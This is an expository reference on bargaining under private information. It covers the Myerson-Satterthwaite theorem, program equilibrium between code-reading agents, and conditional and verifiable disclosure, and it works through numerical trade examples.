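# Private information and conditional disclosure in bargaining between programmable agents

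## Bargaining with secrets, and agents that read each other's code

Two parties bargain under private information when each knows something about the deal that the other does not, most often the highest price they would pay or the lowest they would accept. Both then have a reason to exaggerate, which can prevent deals that would have left both better off. Economists developed the theory of this problem for people and firms. More recently, researchers have asked whether computer programs could bargain better, since a program's owner can show the other side the rules it will follow and make them binding. Their work centres on conditional disclosure, in which an agent proves its private value to a counterpart only if the counterpart's program meets a stated condition, typically that it will prove its own value in return and carry out an agreed deal.

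A seller has one object that a buyer might want. Giving it up costs the seller either 0 or 8, and it is worth either 10 or 2 to the buyer. Each knows their own figure and considers the other's two figures equally likely. Suppose the cost is 0 and the value is 10. Any price in between would suit both, and together they would gain 10. But the seller, hoping for a high price, insists that he cannot go below 8, and the buyer, hoping for a low one, insists that the object is worth only 2 to her. No price fits both claims, so they don't trade.

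In game theory, a player's *type* is everything the player privately knows that matters to the game. Here it is a single number, the seller's cost or the buyer's value. The *common prior* is the probability distribution over types that all players share before each learns their own. Here each of the four pairs has probability one quarter. Games of this kind go back to a model John Harsanyi published in 1967. Myerson's Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007), uses the same buyer and seller with every figure ten times as large.

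Both traders can have reason to exaggerate. Suppose a mediator asks the seller for his cost and the buyer for her value, recommends a sale whenever the value is higher, and sets the price halfway between. A seller with cost 0 who expects an honest buyer gets 5 or 1 by telling the truth, an average of 3. If he claims a cost of 8, he loses the sale to the buyer who values the object at 2 but gets 9 from the one who values it at 10, an average of 4.5. A buyer with value 10 who expects an honest seller has the same incentive to claim 2. Once both expect exaggeration, there is one equilibrium (a set of strategies from which neither gains by switching alone) in which the seller with cost 0 claims 8 with probability 0.6, and the buyer with value 10 claims 2 with the same probability. The sale between these two, which would produce the largest gain, then fails 36 per cent of the time. Averaged over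 the four pairs of types, the traders together gain 2 out of a possible 3.5. Myerson also describes two equilibria in which only one side exaggerates. Those lose 0.5 instead of 1.5, but most of the gain goes to the side that lies.

### When a deal counts as good

A trader's evaluation of a bargaining plan depends on what the trader knows at the time. At the *ex ante* stage, nobody knows any type, so a trader can only average over all possible outcomes. At the *interim* stage, traders know their own type but not the other's, and a trader's expected payoff is called the interim payoff. At the *ex post* stage, all types are known. *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information* (Holmstrom and Myerson, 1983) compares six concepts of efficiency, which differ in the stage at which welfare is measured and in whether the players' incentives count as a constraint.

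The strictest standard here ignores incentives altogether. A plan is *ex post efficient* if, given everyone's actual types, no other outcome is better for someone and worse for no one. Write x(t) for the outcome that the plan prescribes when the players have types t, and uᵢ for the payoff of player i. Then there must be no t and no alternative outcome y for which

uᵢ(y, t) ≥ uᵢ(x(t), t) for every player i, with a strict inequality for at least one.

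For a buyer and a seller who can pay each other, this means trading whenever the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost and never when it is below that cost.

A plan that depends on types needs to find them out, and the players may lie. Let Uᵢ(s | t) be the interim payoff of a player i who has type t and claims type s while everyone else is honest. The plan is *incentive compatible* if no player gains by claiming a type other than their own:

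Uᵢ(t | t) ≥ Uᵢ(s | t) for every player i, true type t and claim s.

Players must also be willing to take part. A plan is *interim individually rational* if it gives every type of every player at least what that type could secure against the others' harshest punishment, where the others choose the punishment without knowing the type. With τ for the punishment and a for the punished player's own action, the condition is

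Uᵢ(t | t) ≥ maxₐ E[uᵢ(a, τ) | t] for every player i and type t.

E averages over the other players' types, which the punished player does not know, and the same τ must be used against every t. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) uses this general form because in many games the others can do real damage to a player who will not cooperate. In the trading example, the worst either side can do is refuse to trade, which leaves the other with zero, so the condition requires only that no type expects a loss.

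A trader who expects to gain can still end up losing, and Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) say explicitly in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that they do not rule this out. For example, a buyer who values a good at 10 might pay 4 in advance to a seller who will deliver only if his cost turns out to be 0, which has a probability of one half. Her expected gain is 1, but she loses 4 if the seller does not deliver.

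Meeting one of these conditions can make another harder to meet. The table compares the mediator's halfway prices with two other plans for the same traders. All three recommend no trade when the value is 2 and the cost is 8.

| Plan | Price at value 10, cost 0 | Price at value 10, cost 8 | Price at value 2, cost 0 | Cost-0 seller: honest / claiming 8 | Cost-8 seller, honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
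| Halfway prices | 5 | 9 | 1 | 3 / 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Flatter prices | 5 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 3.75 / 3.75 | −0.25 |
| Fixed price of 5 | 5 | no trade | no trade | 2.5 / 0 | 0 |

Halfway pricing would be ex post efficient if both traders told the truth, and every type would be willing to take part, but it is not incentive compatible. Under the flatter prices, a seller with cost 0 does exactly as well by being honest as by lying, but a seller with cost 8 has to sell at 7.5 whenever the buyer has the high value. He would agree to the plan before learning his cost, when each trader can expect to gain 1.75 from it, and stay away once he knows his cost is 8. Myerson and Satterthwaite describe the same defect in earlier rules by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet. Those rules are incentive compatible and efficient and need no outside subsidy, but a trader who knows their own type may expect to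 do worse than with no trade at all.

The fixed price gives nobody a reason to lie or stay away, but it rules out both smaller deals, which lowers the average joint gain from 3.5 to 2.5.

The conflict can disappear with other numbers. Myerson and Satterthwaite mention a seller who values the good at 1 or 4 and a buyer who values it at 0 or 3, each with probability one half. The rule "sell at 2 if both are willing" then meets all three conditions, because there are gains from trade only when the seller's value is 1 and the buyer's is 3, and both accept a price of 2 in that case.

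### Talk, proof, and proof on a condition

Everything so far assumes that traders can make claims but can't prove them. A seller whose cost is 8 can say so, but a seller whose cost is 0 can just as easily say the same, so the mediator has to reward honesty through the terms of the deal.

A trader can sometimes prove his private information instead of just asserting it. Suppose the seller holds an audited invoice that shows his cost. He may withhold it, but he cannot produce an invoice for 8 if his cost is 0. Under *verifiable disclosure*, a player can reveal his type in a form that cannot be faked, so he may stay silent but not lie. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's formal version, a player announces a set of types that must contain his true type. Announcing the set of all types amounts to silence, and announcing a set with a single member reveals his type completely.

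Proof is risky for the person who gives it. If the seller with cost 0 shows his invoice and the buyer then names the price, she can offer slightly more than 0 and keep almost the whole gain of 10. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) starts from this danger, that a principal, the party who sets the terms, will use knowledge of an agent's type to make taking part barely worthwhile for that agent. A seller who foresees this keeps the invoice to himself, and the buyer still has to guess his cost.

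The seller has to hand over his proof before he knows what the buyer will do with it. Under *conditional disclosure*, the seller's agent shows the invoice only if the buyer's agent has already committed to show her value and to trade at the halfway price. With a cost of 0 and a value of 10, the price is then 5 and each gains 5. A human seller could hardly enforce this condition without a trusted go-between, because he cannot inspect what the buyer has privately decided to do. If the buyer acts through a program, the seller's agent can inspect its code.

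### Programs that read each other

Moshe Tennenholtz formalized this idea in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). He started from an observation he credits to John von Neumann, that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare. In a *program game*, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action directly. Each program can refer to the text of the others, and the programs' outputs are the players' actions. A *program equilibrium* is a set of submitted programs from which no player gains by switching to another program.

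His example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, played once. Two programmers each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. If both open their space, each gets 2; if both refuse, each gets 1. If only one opens it, that programmer gets 0 and the other gets 3. Any payoffs in the same order will do. In the ordinary game, refusing is better whatever the other does, so both refuse and get 1 each.

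Now let each submit this program:

*If the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate; otherwise, defect.*

When both programmers submit this program, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each programmer gets 2. If one programmer submits anything else, the texts differ, the remaining copy defects, and the programmer who switched gets at most 1. Neither can gain by switching, so the pair of copies is a program equilibrium. The program only compares two texts, so it avoids an endless loop in which each program predicts the other's predictions.

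Researchers, including Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, now often call this copy-matching program CliqueBot. Duclaux and colleagues also point out that two programs that defect no matter what they read are still an equilibrium. Reading code therefore makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. The matching is also brittle, since a program that behaves identically but has one extra space in its text would not match.

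Full access to the other side's code is a strong assumption. Duclaux and colleagues note that in most practical settings one agent sees only part of another. For instance, it may be able to query a deployed model without seeing its weights, or it may know only that both agents come from the same company. They therefore also study partial transparency, in which each program receives a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code.

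### Reading a strategy and reading a secret

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players know all the payoffs, so each only needs to learn what the other will do, and can learn it by reading the other's code. The trading example is different because a strategy there assigns an action to each possible type. A seller's program might run: "if my cost is 0, accept any price from 1 up; if my cost is 8, accept any price from 9 up." A buyer who reads this program knows how each type of seller would behave but not which type she is facing, because the cost is an input stored outside the program's text. The invoice shows her the cost but not the lowest price the seller would accept.

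Matching programs do not ensure truthful reports either. Suppose both traders submit the same program, which trades at the halfway price with any exact copy of itself. Both are then committed to the program's rule, but each must still enter a figure. The seller with cost 0 can enter 8 and earn 4.5 instead of 3, just as he could with the human mediator, because the commitment only fixes how the program uses his figure and does not require the figure to be true.

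The opposite failure is to reveal too much. DiGiovanni and Clifton warn that once a player shares source code, the counterpart may be able to read the private information in it and give nothing in return. One remedy they suggest is to build agents in modules, so that the owner can show the code for the strategy and hide the code that holds the private value. But a seller who submits one program when his cost is 0 and a different one when it is 8 still reveals his cost through his strategy, even if he hides the number itself. Conditional disclosure therefore requires agents that show their strategies but hide their values until the condition is met. It also requires a way to reveal those values that the other side can trust.

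Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, under standard conditions, no rules of trade can prevent all the losses that private values cause. In 2022, DiGiovanni and Clifton first circulated a theorem about players who can disclose their private information on the condition that the other player commits to do the same. The rest of this reference is about whether agents that read each other's strategies, and reveal their private values only to a counterpart bound to do likewise, can complete the deals that secrecy prevents, and what it would take to build such agents.

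## 1983: why private values block efficient trade

None of the three pricing plans for the example met all three conditions. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that, in a large class of trading problems, no plan can meet all three.

Their theorem concerns one seller with one indivisible object and one buyer. No way of trading is at once incentive compatible, interim individually rational and ex post efficient if all of the following hold:

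- The seller's cost and the buyer's value are independent, so knowing one tells you nothing about the other.
- Each figure can fall anywhere in a continuous range, with no gaps, and the two ranges overlap.
- Each trader's own figure is all that matters to that trader, and both are risk neutral, meaning that they care only about their average gain in money.
- Taking part is voluntary, and traders decide once they know their own figure.
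- No outsider contributes money, so the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays.
- Traders cannot prove their figures.

The last assumption is implicit in the model, where a trader can report any figure in the range.

The overlap matters because it leaves the traders unsure whether they should trade at all. If the highest possible cost were below the lowest possible value, they could fix a price in between and always trade at it. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000) adds that the private information must be about the valuations themselves. If each side knew the other's valuation and was unsure only how impatient the other was, they could again fix a price between the two valuations and trade at it.

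The theorem covers haggling, sealed bids and arbitration as well as mediators who ask for figures, because of the *revelation principle*. For any equilibrium of any bargaining procedure, a mediator could ask both traders for their figures, work out what each would have done in that equilibrium, and carry out the result. If a trader could gain by lying to this mediator, he could also have gained in the original procedure by acting as if his figure were different, so the original behaviour would not have been an equilibrium. A mediator with honest clients can therefore achieve whatever any procedure can, and it is enough to prove the theorem for such mediators.

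### What honesty costs

Take a buyer with value v, and let q(v) be the probability that she gets the object if she reports v. She could report a slightly lower value, v − d. She would then get the terms meant for a buyer with that value, but each time she got the object it would be worth d more to her. The lie would bring her the lower buyer's expected gain plus d × q(v − d), and honesty has to pay at least as well. The lower buyer, for her part, must not want to overstate her value. Adding up these small steps from the lowest possible value, v₀, gives

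U(v) = U(v₀) + ∫ q(t) dt, with t running from v₀ to v.

U is the buyer's interim payoff. U(v₀) cannot be negative because taking part is voluntary. The integral is the buyer's *information rent*, the gain she must receive so that she does not understate her value for the object. The seller earns a similar rent, which grows as his cost falls below c₁, the highest possible cost.

Efficiency determines how large these rents are. Write F(t) for the probability that the cost is below t, and G(t) for the probability that the value is below t. An efficient procedure gives the object to a buyer with value t whenever the cost is lower, so q(t) = F(t). In the same way, a seller with cost t must sell with probability 1 − G(t). Averaged over all possible buyers, the buyer's rent comes to

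∫ F(t)(1 − G(t)) dt over the range of values,

and the seller's average rent is the same integral over the range of costs.

The gains from trade have the same form. When a trade is worthwhile, the gain v − c is the length of the gap between cost and value, and a given number t lies inside that gap with probability F(t)(1 − G(t)). The average gain is therefore this integral taken once over both ranges together. The rents count the overlap twice, so they exceed the gains by

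∫ F(t)(1 − G(t)) dt, with t running from v₀ to c₁.

This is positive whenever the ranges overlap. It is also the smallest subsidy with which an outsider could make efficient trade possible.

Ausubel and colleagues give a shorter proof. They start with a rule under which the buyer pays the seller's cost and the seller receives the buyer's value. Each trader then does best by being honest, whatever the other does, because each receives the entire gain from trade. But the trade produces that gain only once, so someone has to supply the same amount again. Entry fees could recover part of this money, but each trader's fee can't exceed the expected gain of the type that gains least, because a higher fee would keep that type away. When the ranges of possible values and costs overlap, the fees never cover the deficit.

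### Costs and values between 0 and 1

Suppose the cost and the value are each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Then F(t) = t and 1 − G(t) = 1 − t, and the full gains from trade average 1/6. Because the two ranges coincide, each side's rent is also 1/6. The rents total 1/3, so an outside sponsor would have to contribute the missing 1/6, which equals the average gains from trade.

Without a sponsor, the traders must give up some worthwhile deals, and the calculation of rents shows which ones. Allowing a trade between value v and cost c produces a gain of v − c. It also raises the rents of buyers with higher values and sellers with lower costs, who could now profit more from posing as v or c. With uniform values these extra rents are 1 − v and c, so the trade contributes, on balance,

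(v − c) − (1 − v) − c = 2(v − c − ½).

A trade creates more gain than rent if its gain is above ½, and less if its gain is below ½. Total gains therefore cover total rents only if the trades that go ahead gain at least ½ on average. If every worthwhile trade went ahead, the average would be only 1/3. The best rule drops the trades with the smallest gains until the average reaches ½, which means allowing trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least ¼. Trade then takes place with probability 9/32, and the expected gain is 9/64, which is 27/32 (about 84 per cent) of the expected gain if every worthwhile trade went ahead.

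A broker who wants a profit restricts trade further. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's calculation, a broker who maximizes profit arranges a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least ½.

A simple sealed-bid game reaches the 84 per cent. In the game that Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983) study in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, the buyer and the seller each write down a price at the same moment. If the buyer's price is at least the seller's, they trade at the average of the two, and otherwise they don't trade. With uniform values there is an equilibrium in which

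the seller asks 2c/3 + 1/4 and the buyer offers 2v/3 + 1/12.

The seller's side is easy to check. If buyers follow their formula, their offers lie evenly between 1/12 and 3/4. A seller who asks a price a then sells with probability (3/2)(3/4 − a), and when he sells he receives 3a/4 + 3/16 on average. His expected gain is

(3/2)(3/4 − a)(3a/4 + 3/16 − c),

which is largest at a = 2c/3 + 1/4. Raising the price further would bring in more per sale but lose too many sales.

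For example, a seller with cost 0.3 asks 0.45. A buyer with value 0.6 offers about 0.48, and they trade at about 0.47. A buyer with value 0.5 offers only about 0.42, so they do not trade, although a sale would have produced a gain of 0.2. In general, trade happens exactly when v − c is at least ¼. Myerson and Satterthwaite therefore conclude that no other bargaining game in which both sides are free not to take part has an equilibrium with higher total gains.

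The simple game matches the theoretical optimum only in special cases like the uniform one. In *Bilateral trade with the sealed bid k-double auction*, Satterthwaite and Williams (1989) show that the game can have many equilibria and that, for generic beliefs about the other trader, all of them perform worse than the best attainable rule. People seem to play the game reasonably well. Across the eight experiments in *The Sealed Bid Mechanism*, subjects captured a large part of the gains from trade and bid roughly as the linear formulas predict.

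### The best rule for the two traders

The theorem does not cover the example with values of 10 or 2 and costs of 0 or 8, because the value and the cost can each be only one of two numbers. Efficient trade is sometimes possible in such cases, as it was with the seller at 1 or 4 and the buyer at 0 or 3, where the low-value buyer never trades and nobody can gain by imitating her. Myerson and Satterthwaite note that spreading even a little probability over the whole of both ranges makes efficiency impossible again. Flesch, Schröder and Vermeulen derive a counterpart of the 1983 condition for finite sets of values in *Implementable and ex-post IR rules in bilateral trading with discrete values*.

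The rents in the running example can be counted directly, using this reference's own arithmetic. Efficient trade gains the traders 3.5 on average, and under it a buyer who reports 2 gets the object half the time. The buyer with value 10 could report 2 and gain 8 more per trade than the low-value buyer does, or 4 more on average. She must therefore gain at least 4 on average from reporting honestly. She appears half the time, so the buyer's side needs an average rent of 2. The seller with cost 0 can imitate the seller with cost 8 in the same way, so the seller's side needs another 2. The rents total 4 but the gains are only 3.5, so efficient trade is impossible.

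The best remedy is to let some of the smaller deals fail. Suppose that the mediator always arranges the deal worth 10 but arranges each deal worth 2 only with probability p. The average gain becomes 2.5 + p. Imitating a weaker type now succeeds less often, and the rents shrink to 4p. They fit within the gains as long as 4p is no more than 2.5 + p, so p can be at most 5/6. Cutting back the largest deal would not help, because that deal adds to the gains without making any lie more attractive. This gives the following rule:

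| Buyer's value | Seller's cost | Gain from a sale | Probability of a sale | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 5/6 | 8 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 5/6 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | −6 | 0 | none |

A buyer with value 10 who tells the truth gains 5 when she meets the seller with cost 0. When she meets the other seller, she gains 2 with probability 5/6, an expected gain of 5/3. Her average across the two sellers is 10/3. If she claims a value of 2, she buys at 2 from the seller with cost 0 with probability 5/6, an expected gain of 5/6 × 8 = 20/3, and gains nothing from the other. Her average is again 10/3, so she has no reason to lie. If the smaller deals always went through at these prices, she would average 4 by lying and 3.5 by telling the truth. A buyer with value 2 gains nothing by telling the truth and would lose money by claiming 10. The seller's calculation mirrors the buyer's.

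The traders together gain 10/3 on average, or about 95 per cent of 3.5. They gain 2.5 with the fixed price of 5, and 2 with halfway pricing when both exaggerate. Agents that could avoid the problem of private information would thus add 1/6 to the best gain possible with honest reporting, but 1.5 to the gain from halfway pricing when both exaggerate.

With only two types on each side, the result depends on the exact numbers. Manea and Maskin (2020) describe a similar market, in which the buyer's value is 1 or 4 and the seller's is 3 or s, where 0 ≤ s < 1. The same calculation gives average gains of 1.5 − s/2 and rents of 1.5 − s/4. Efficient trade is possible only if s = 0, when gains and rents are equal.

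### Which assumptions matter

Dropping the assumption that values and costs are independent can restore efficiency. Suppose that high values tend to go with high costs, so that a buyer with value 10 faces cost 0 with probability 0.4 and cost 8 with probability 0.6, while for a buyer with value 2 these probabilities are reversed. The prices remain 5, 8 and 2, but every worthwhile deal now goes through. An honest buyer with value 10 gains 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.2. If she claims 2, she gains 8 with probability 0.4, which is also 3.2. Lying no longer gives her an advantage because she would lose the sale more often. If high values tended to go with low costs instead, lying would be more tempting at these prices.

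In *Correlated Information and Mechanism Design*, McAfee and Reny (1992) give conditions under which two-person bargaining with correlated types has an efficient solution. The buyer's payment depends on the seller's information, which makes it possible to recover most of the rents. They regard the usual conflict between private information and efficiency as an artefact of assuming that types are independent.

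Whether efficient trade is possible also depends on how ownership is divided beforehand. *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer, 1987) considers partners who each own a share of an asset and want it to go to whoever values it most. They can always achieve this if their shares are equal, whatever the distribution of values, but never if one partner owns the whole asset. With two partners and values uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, they can achieve it as long as neither owns more than about 79 per cent.

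This is because a partner with a middling value does not know whether he will buy or sell. Overstating his value helps him if he sells but hurts him if he buys, so he needs no payment to be honest. Cramton and colleagues also give a bidding game that allocates the asset efficiently. When two equal partners have uniformly distributed values, each bids half the square of his value, and the higher bidder takes the asset and pays the other the difference between the bids. If their values are 0.8 and 0.4, the bids are 0.32 and 0.08, and the first partner buys the second's half for 0.24. That half was worth 0.2 to the second partner and is worth 0.4 to the first, so both are better off.

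They started from a proposal by the US Federal Communications Commission to allocate cellular-telephone licences by lottery. Before the draw, each applicant in effect owns an equal share, and the group could divide the licence efficiently. After the draw, one applicant owns the whole licence, and private values again block efficient trade even if resale is legal. A seller who owns the whole object when bargaining begins is in the same position as the lottery winner. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, Figueroa and Skreta (2026) study negotiations between two people over two assets at once.

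More competition reduces the loss but does not eliminate it. Ausubel and colleagues report that with m buyers and m sellers in a market that sets one price for all, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/m². Traders may also do better if they know less about their own valuations. *Information structures in bilateral trade* (2023) gives an example with uniform values in which coarser information raises the gains from 9/64 to 4/27, or 88.9 per cent of the maximum. The buyer knows only whether her value is above 1/3, and the seller only whether his cost is below 2/3. Both then accept a price of ½ whenever trade is worthwhile given what they know, and neither has finer information to exploit.

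Trade can collapse altogether if the seller's secret also affects what the object is worth to the buyer, as with the condition of a used car. Ausubel and colleagues consider a seller whose value s is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and a buyer who values the same object at β times s. For any β between 1 and 2, a sale would always benefit both, yet no incentive-compatible and voluntary procedure produces any trade. At a price p, only sellers with s below p would sell, and their objects are worth βp/2 to the buyer on average, which is less than p.

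### Binding rules without proof

Stronger commitment alone does not remove the inefficiency, because the theorem already covers traders who can bind themselves to any rule they like. The best rules rely on the mediator never changing the terms after hearing the reports. With uniform values, there is a 7/32 chance that the sealed offers reveal a gain that is positive but smaller than ¼, and both traders must then give up a deal that they know would benefit them. In the running example, the mediator has to turn down one in six of the deals worth 2. Ausubel and colleagues consider it a weakness of this kind of theory that it "allows too much commitment", since real bargainers may be unable to give up a gain they know is available.

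Ordinary offers and counteroffers don't help either. Ausubel and colleagues show that the impossibility extends to bargaining over time if both sides discount the future at the same rate. Delay replaces the chance that the deal fails, because waiting until a deal has lost a sixth of its present value deters a lie just as well as cancelling the deal one time in six.

The same reasoning applies to programs that read each other and bind their owners, as long as each owner can still refuse to trade, because the revelation principle covers this bargaining procedure too. Sellers with different costs could submit the same program, so its text may suggest its owner's cost but can't prove it. In the running example, no equilibrium between programs that rely on unproved figures can be worth more than 10/3 on average.

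Proof removes the need for rents that deter traders from lying about their values. Suppose the mediator arranges a sale only if both traders prove their values, and then sets the price halfway between them. The buyer with value 10 can no longer pass for the buyer with value 2, and she gets nothing if she stays silent. As long as the price rule binds both traders, every type does at least as well by proving its value as by staying silent, all the worthwhile trades take place, and the average gain is the full 3.5.

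## From the 1980s: when voluntary proof of private facts is enough

The mediator in the last calculation refused to arrange a sale for anyone who stayed silent. Traders who bargain directly have no such rule, so each must decide whether to prove anything and what to infer if the other doesn't. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate papers that the informed side may still reveal everything voluntarily.

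### What buyers infer from silence

Suppose a seller owns a used machine worth 3, 6 or 9 to any buyer, with equal probability. Only he knows the value, but he has an inspection report that proves it and costs nothing to show. Several buyers compete for the machine, so they bid the price up to what they expect it to be worth. If sellers never showed their reports, the price would be 6.

A seller whose machine is worth 9 can do better than that by showing his report. Once these sellers show their reports, buyers know that a silent seller's machine is worth 3 or 6, and they offer him 4.5. A seller whose machine is worth 6 then gains by showing his report too. Only sellers whose machines are worth 3 stay silent, so buyers offer 3 to anyone who shows no report.

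Economists call this chain of reasoning *unraveling*. Buyers can work through all of it in advance and offer silent sellers 3 from the start.

*From Design to Disclosure* argues separately that full disclosure is an equilibrium and that it is the only equilibrium outcome. It is an equilibrium because a seller gains nothing by staying silent if buyers assume the worst about silent sellers. It is the only equilibrium outcome because, in any other, buyers would be unable to tell some group of sellers apart and would pay each of them the average value of the group's machines. The seller with the best machine in the group would then get more by showing his report.

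Not everyone benefits when proof is possible. The seller with the worst machine gets 3, but would have got 6 if nobody could prove anything. *From Design to Disclosure* describes a similar worry about health insurance, that people who are allowed to disclose genetic test results might in effect be forced to. With this concern in mind, the US Congress passed a law in 2008 that bars health insurers from basing contracts on such tests.

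### Which types want to pass for which

Machines have an obvious order from worst to best, so buyers know what to assume about a silent seller, but in other games there may be no worst assumption. Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet (2014), in *Certifiable Pre-Play Communication*, asked when players who can prove their information will reveal all of it. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, the first version of their paper, summarize the resulting condition with a diagram that has a point for each of a player's types. An arrow runs from type s to type t if a player of type s would rather be taken for t than have the others know the truth. If no path of arrows returns to its starting point, an equilibrium exists in which everyone discloses everything.

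This is because, without such a cycle, every group of types contains at least one that no other member wants to pass for. Hagenbach and colleagues call this the worst-case type in their online appendix. The other players can treat anyone who is silent or vague as the worst-case type among those who could have sent that message, so nobody gains by being vague. In the machine example, the arrows run from 3 to 6, from 3 to 9 and from 6 to 9. They form no cycle, and the worst-case type in any group is the seller with the cheapest machine.

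A cycle can arise with only two types. Suppose a shopkeeper has leased premises in either the north or the south of a town, and a rival wants to open next door to her. She earns 6 if he opens at the other end of town and 2 if he opens beside her, so she wants him to think her shop is at the opposite end from where it is. If he assumes that a silent shopkeeper is in the north, the southern type stays silent and earns 6. If he assumes the south, the northern type does the same. If he tosses a coin, both types earn 4 on average by staying silent and only 2 by proving where they are. Whatever he assumes about silence, at least one type stays silent, so full disclosure cannot be an equilibrium.

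Hagenbach and Perez-Richet tested the theory behind such diagrams in a laboratory experiment, *Communication with Evidence in the Lab* (2018). Senders whose interests matched the receiver's disclosed fully, while others sent vague messages. Receivers did better in games without a cycle and senders did better in games with one, as the theory would suggest. But the data largely fitted a model in which the players were not in equilibrium.

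### Proof in the trade example

To apply this to the buyer whose value is 10 or 2 and the seller whose cost is 0 or 8, suppose that both can prove their figures at no cost and that traders always split a known gain equally. The equal split is the outcome of bargaining once the figures are known, not a rule that anyone enforces.

These are the mediator's halfway prices again, so a buyer with value 10 would rather pass for one with value 2, which would raise her average gain from 3 to 4.5. A buyer with value 2 has no reason to pass for one with value 10, since sellers would then ask 5 or 9 and she would have to refuse. The buyer's only arrow therefore runs from value 10 to value 2, and the seller's only arrow likewise runs from cost 0 to cost 8.

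This gives the following equilibrium. The buyer with value 2 proves it, and the seller with cost 8 proves his cost. Each treats a silent counterpart as the other type:

| Buyer | Seller | What each concludes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| silent | silent | value 10, cost 0 | sale at 5 |
| silent | proves 8 | value 10, cost 8 | sale at 9 |
| proves 2 | silent | value 2, cost 0 | sale at 1 |
| proves 2 | proves 8 | value 2, cost 8 | no sale |

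The buyer who values the good at 2 gains 0.5 on average by proving her value, and would gain nothing by staying silent. The buyer who values it at 10 can't prove a value of 2, so staying silent no longer hides her value. Every worthwhile sale takes place, and the traders together gain the full 3.5.

Without proof, even a perfectly binding rule could achieve only 10/3. So in plain bilateral trade, the ability to prove one's figures can achieve most of what seemed to require binding commitments. Agents that could show each other a reliable valuation would not need to read each other's code, provided they could count on the even split.

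### When the other side names the price

The even split matters because it gives the buyer worth 2 something to gain from proof. Suppose instead that the seller names a price after seeing what the buyer discloses, and that she can only accept or refuse. If she proves a value of 2, a seller with cost 0 asks for 2 and she gains nothing. (A buyer accepts a price equal to her value, or a hair below it.)

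The low-value buyer is now indifferent between proof and silence, so there is more than one equilibrium. If she proves her value, all the worthwhile sales still happen. If she stays silent, a seller with cost 0 can't tell her from a buyer whose value is 10. He can ask for 2 and sell for certain, or ask for 10 and sell half the time, for an average of 5. He therefore asks for 10 and loses the sale to the low-value buyer. The average joint gain falls from 3.5 to 3, which is less than a binding rule could achieve without any proof. The seller keeps the whole gain in both equilibria, and even the slightest cost of disclosing would make the low-value buyer prefer silence.

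The arrows are the same as under the even split, so the no-cycle condition still guarantees that full disclosure is an equilibrium, but not that players will reach it. The argument that ruled out every other outcome for the machine required some type to gain strictly by proving itself, and here no type does.

In *Voluntary disclosure in bilateral transactions*, Glode, Opp and Zhang (2018) trace the difference to who has power over the price. In Milgrom's model all traders take the price as given, and in Grossman's the informed party sets it. In their own model, the uninformed party makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, so the informed party can profit only from what it keeps secret.

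A buyer in this position may still gain by revealing part of her information. In one of their examples, the object is worth 0.5 to the seller, and the buyer's value is uniformly distributed between 1 and 2, so a sale is always worthwhile. But if the seller asks a price p between 1 and 2, he sells with probability 2 − p and gains p − 0.5 from a sale. His best price is therefore 1.25, and a quarter of the worthwhile sales don't happen.

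Now suppose the buyer proves only whether her value is above or below 1.25. If it is above, the seller still asks 1.25, because he had already given up on selling to anyone below that. If it is below, he does best to ask 1, and she accepts, so every sale takes place. The buyer's average gain rises from about 0.28 to 0.31 and the seller's from about 0.56 to 0.69, which increases their combined gain by 19 per cent. If she proved her exact value, he would charge that amount and she would gain nothing.

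Glode and colleagues show that this holds generally in their model. A buyer who can commit to a disclosure plan before learning her value chooses one that reveals only part of it, and trade is then efficient. If she chooses what to disclose after learning her value, full, partial and no disclosure can each be an equilibrium. This is because the seller can respond to an unexpected disclosure as if the buyer had the highest value consistent with it, so she gains nothing by deviating. In this case, they get partial disclosure and efficient trade only if they rule out equilibria that fail a further test, such as that no other equilibrium is better for some types of buyer and worse for none.

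*From Design to Disclosure* finds still more possible outcomes by comparing voluntary disclosure with *information design*, in which the informed party commits in advance to a scheme for informing the other side. Under its assumptions, any pair of average payoffs that such a scheme can produce can also arise, at least approximately, in an equilibrium of voluntary disclosure. When the informed party is a buyer and the seller names the price, she may get much of the gain from trade in some of these outcomes and none in others.

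Partial proof cannot help the buyer whose value is 10 or 2. With only two possible values, she can either prove hers or say nothing. A seller with cost 0 would ask silent buyers for 2 only if at most one in five of them had value 10; otherwise he would earn more by asking for 10. But half of all buyers have value 10, and all of them would stay silent to get a price of 2. The buyer therefore gains nothing in any equilibrium, however good her proof, unless something binds the seller's price before she discloses.

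### Costs, missing proof and bundled secrets

Unraveling can also fail when the uninformed side has no power over the price. One reason is the cost of proof, as Boyan Jovanovic and Robert Verrecchia showed in the early 1980s. Suppose the inspection report on the machine costs 2 to show. If buyers expect only the seller whose machine is worth 9 to show it, they offer 4.5 for a machine without a report. That seller still discloses, because he nets 7. The seller whose machine is worth 6 would net only 4 by proving it, so he stays silent, as buyers expected. In the trade example with an even split, the buyer whose value is 2 gains only 0.5 on average from proof and would pay at most that much for it.

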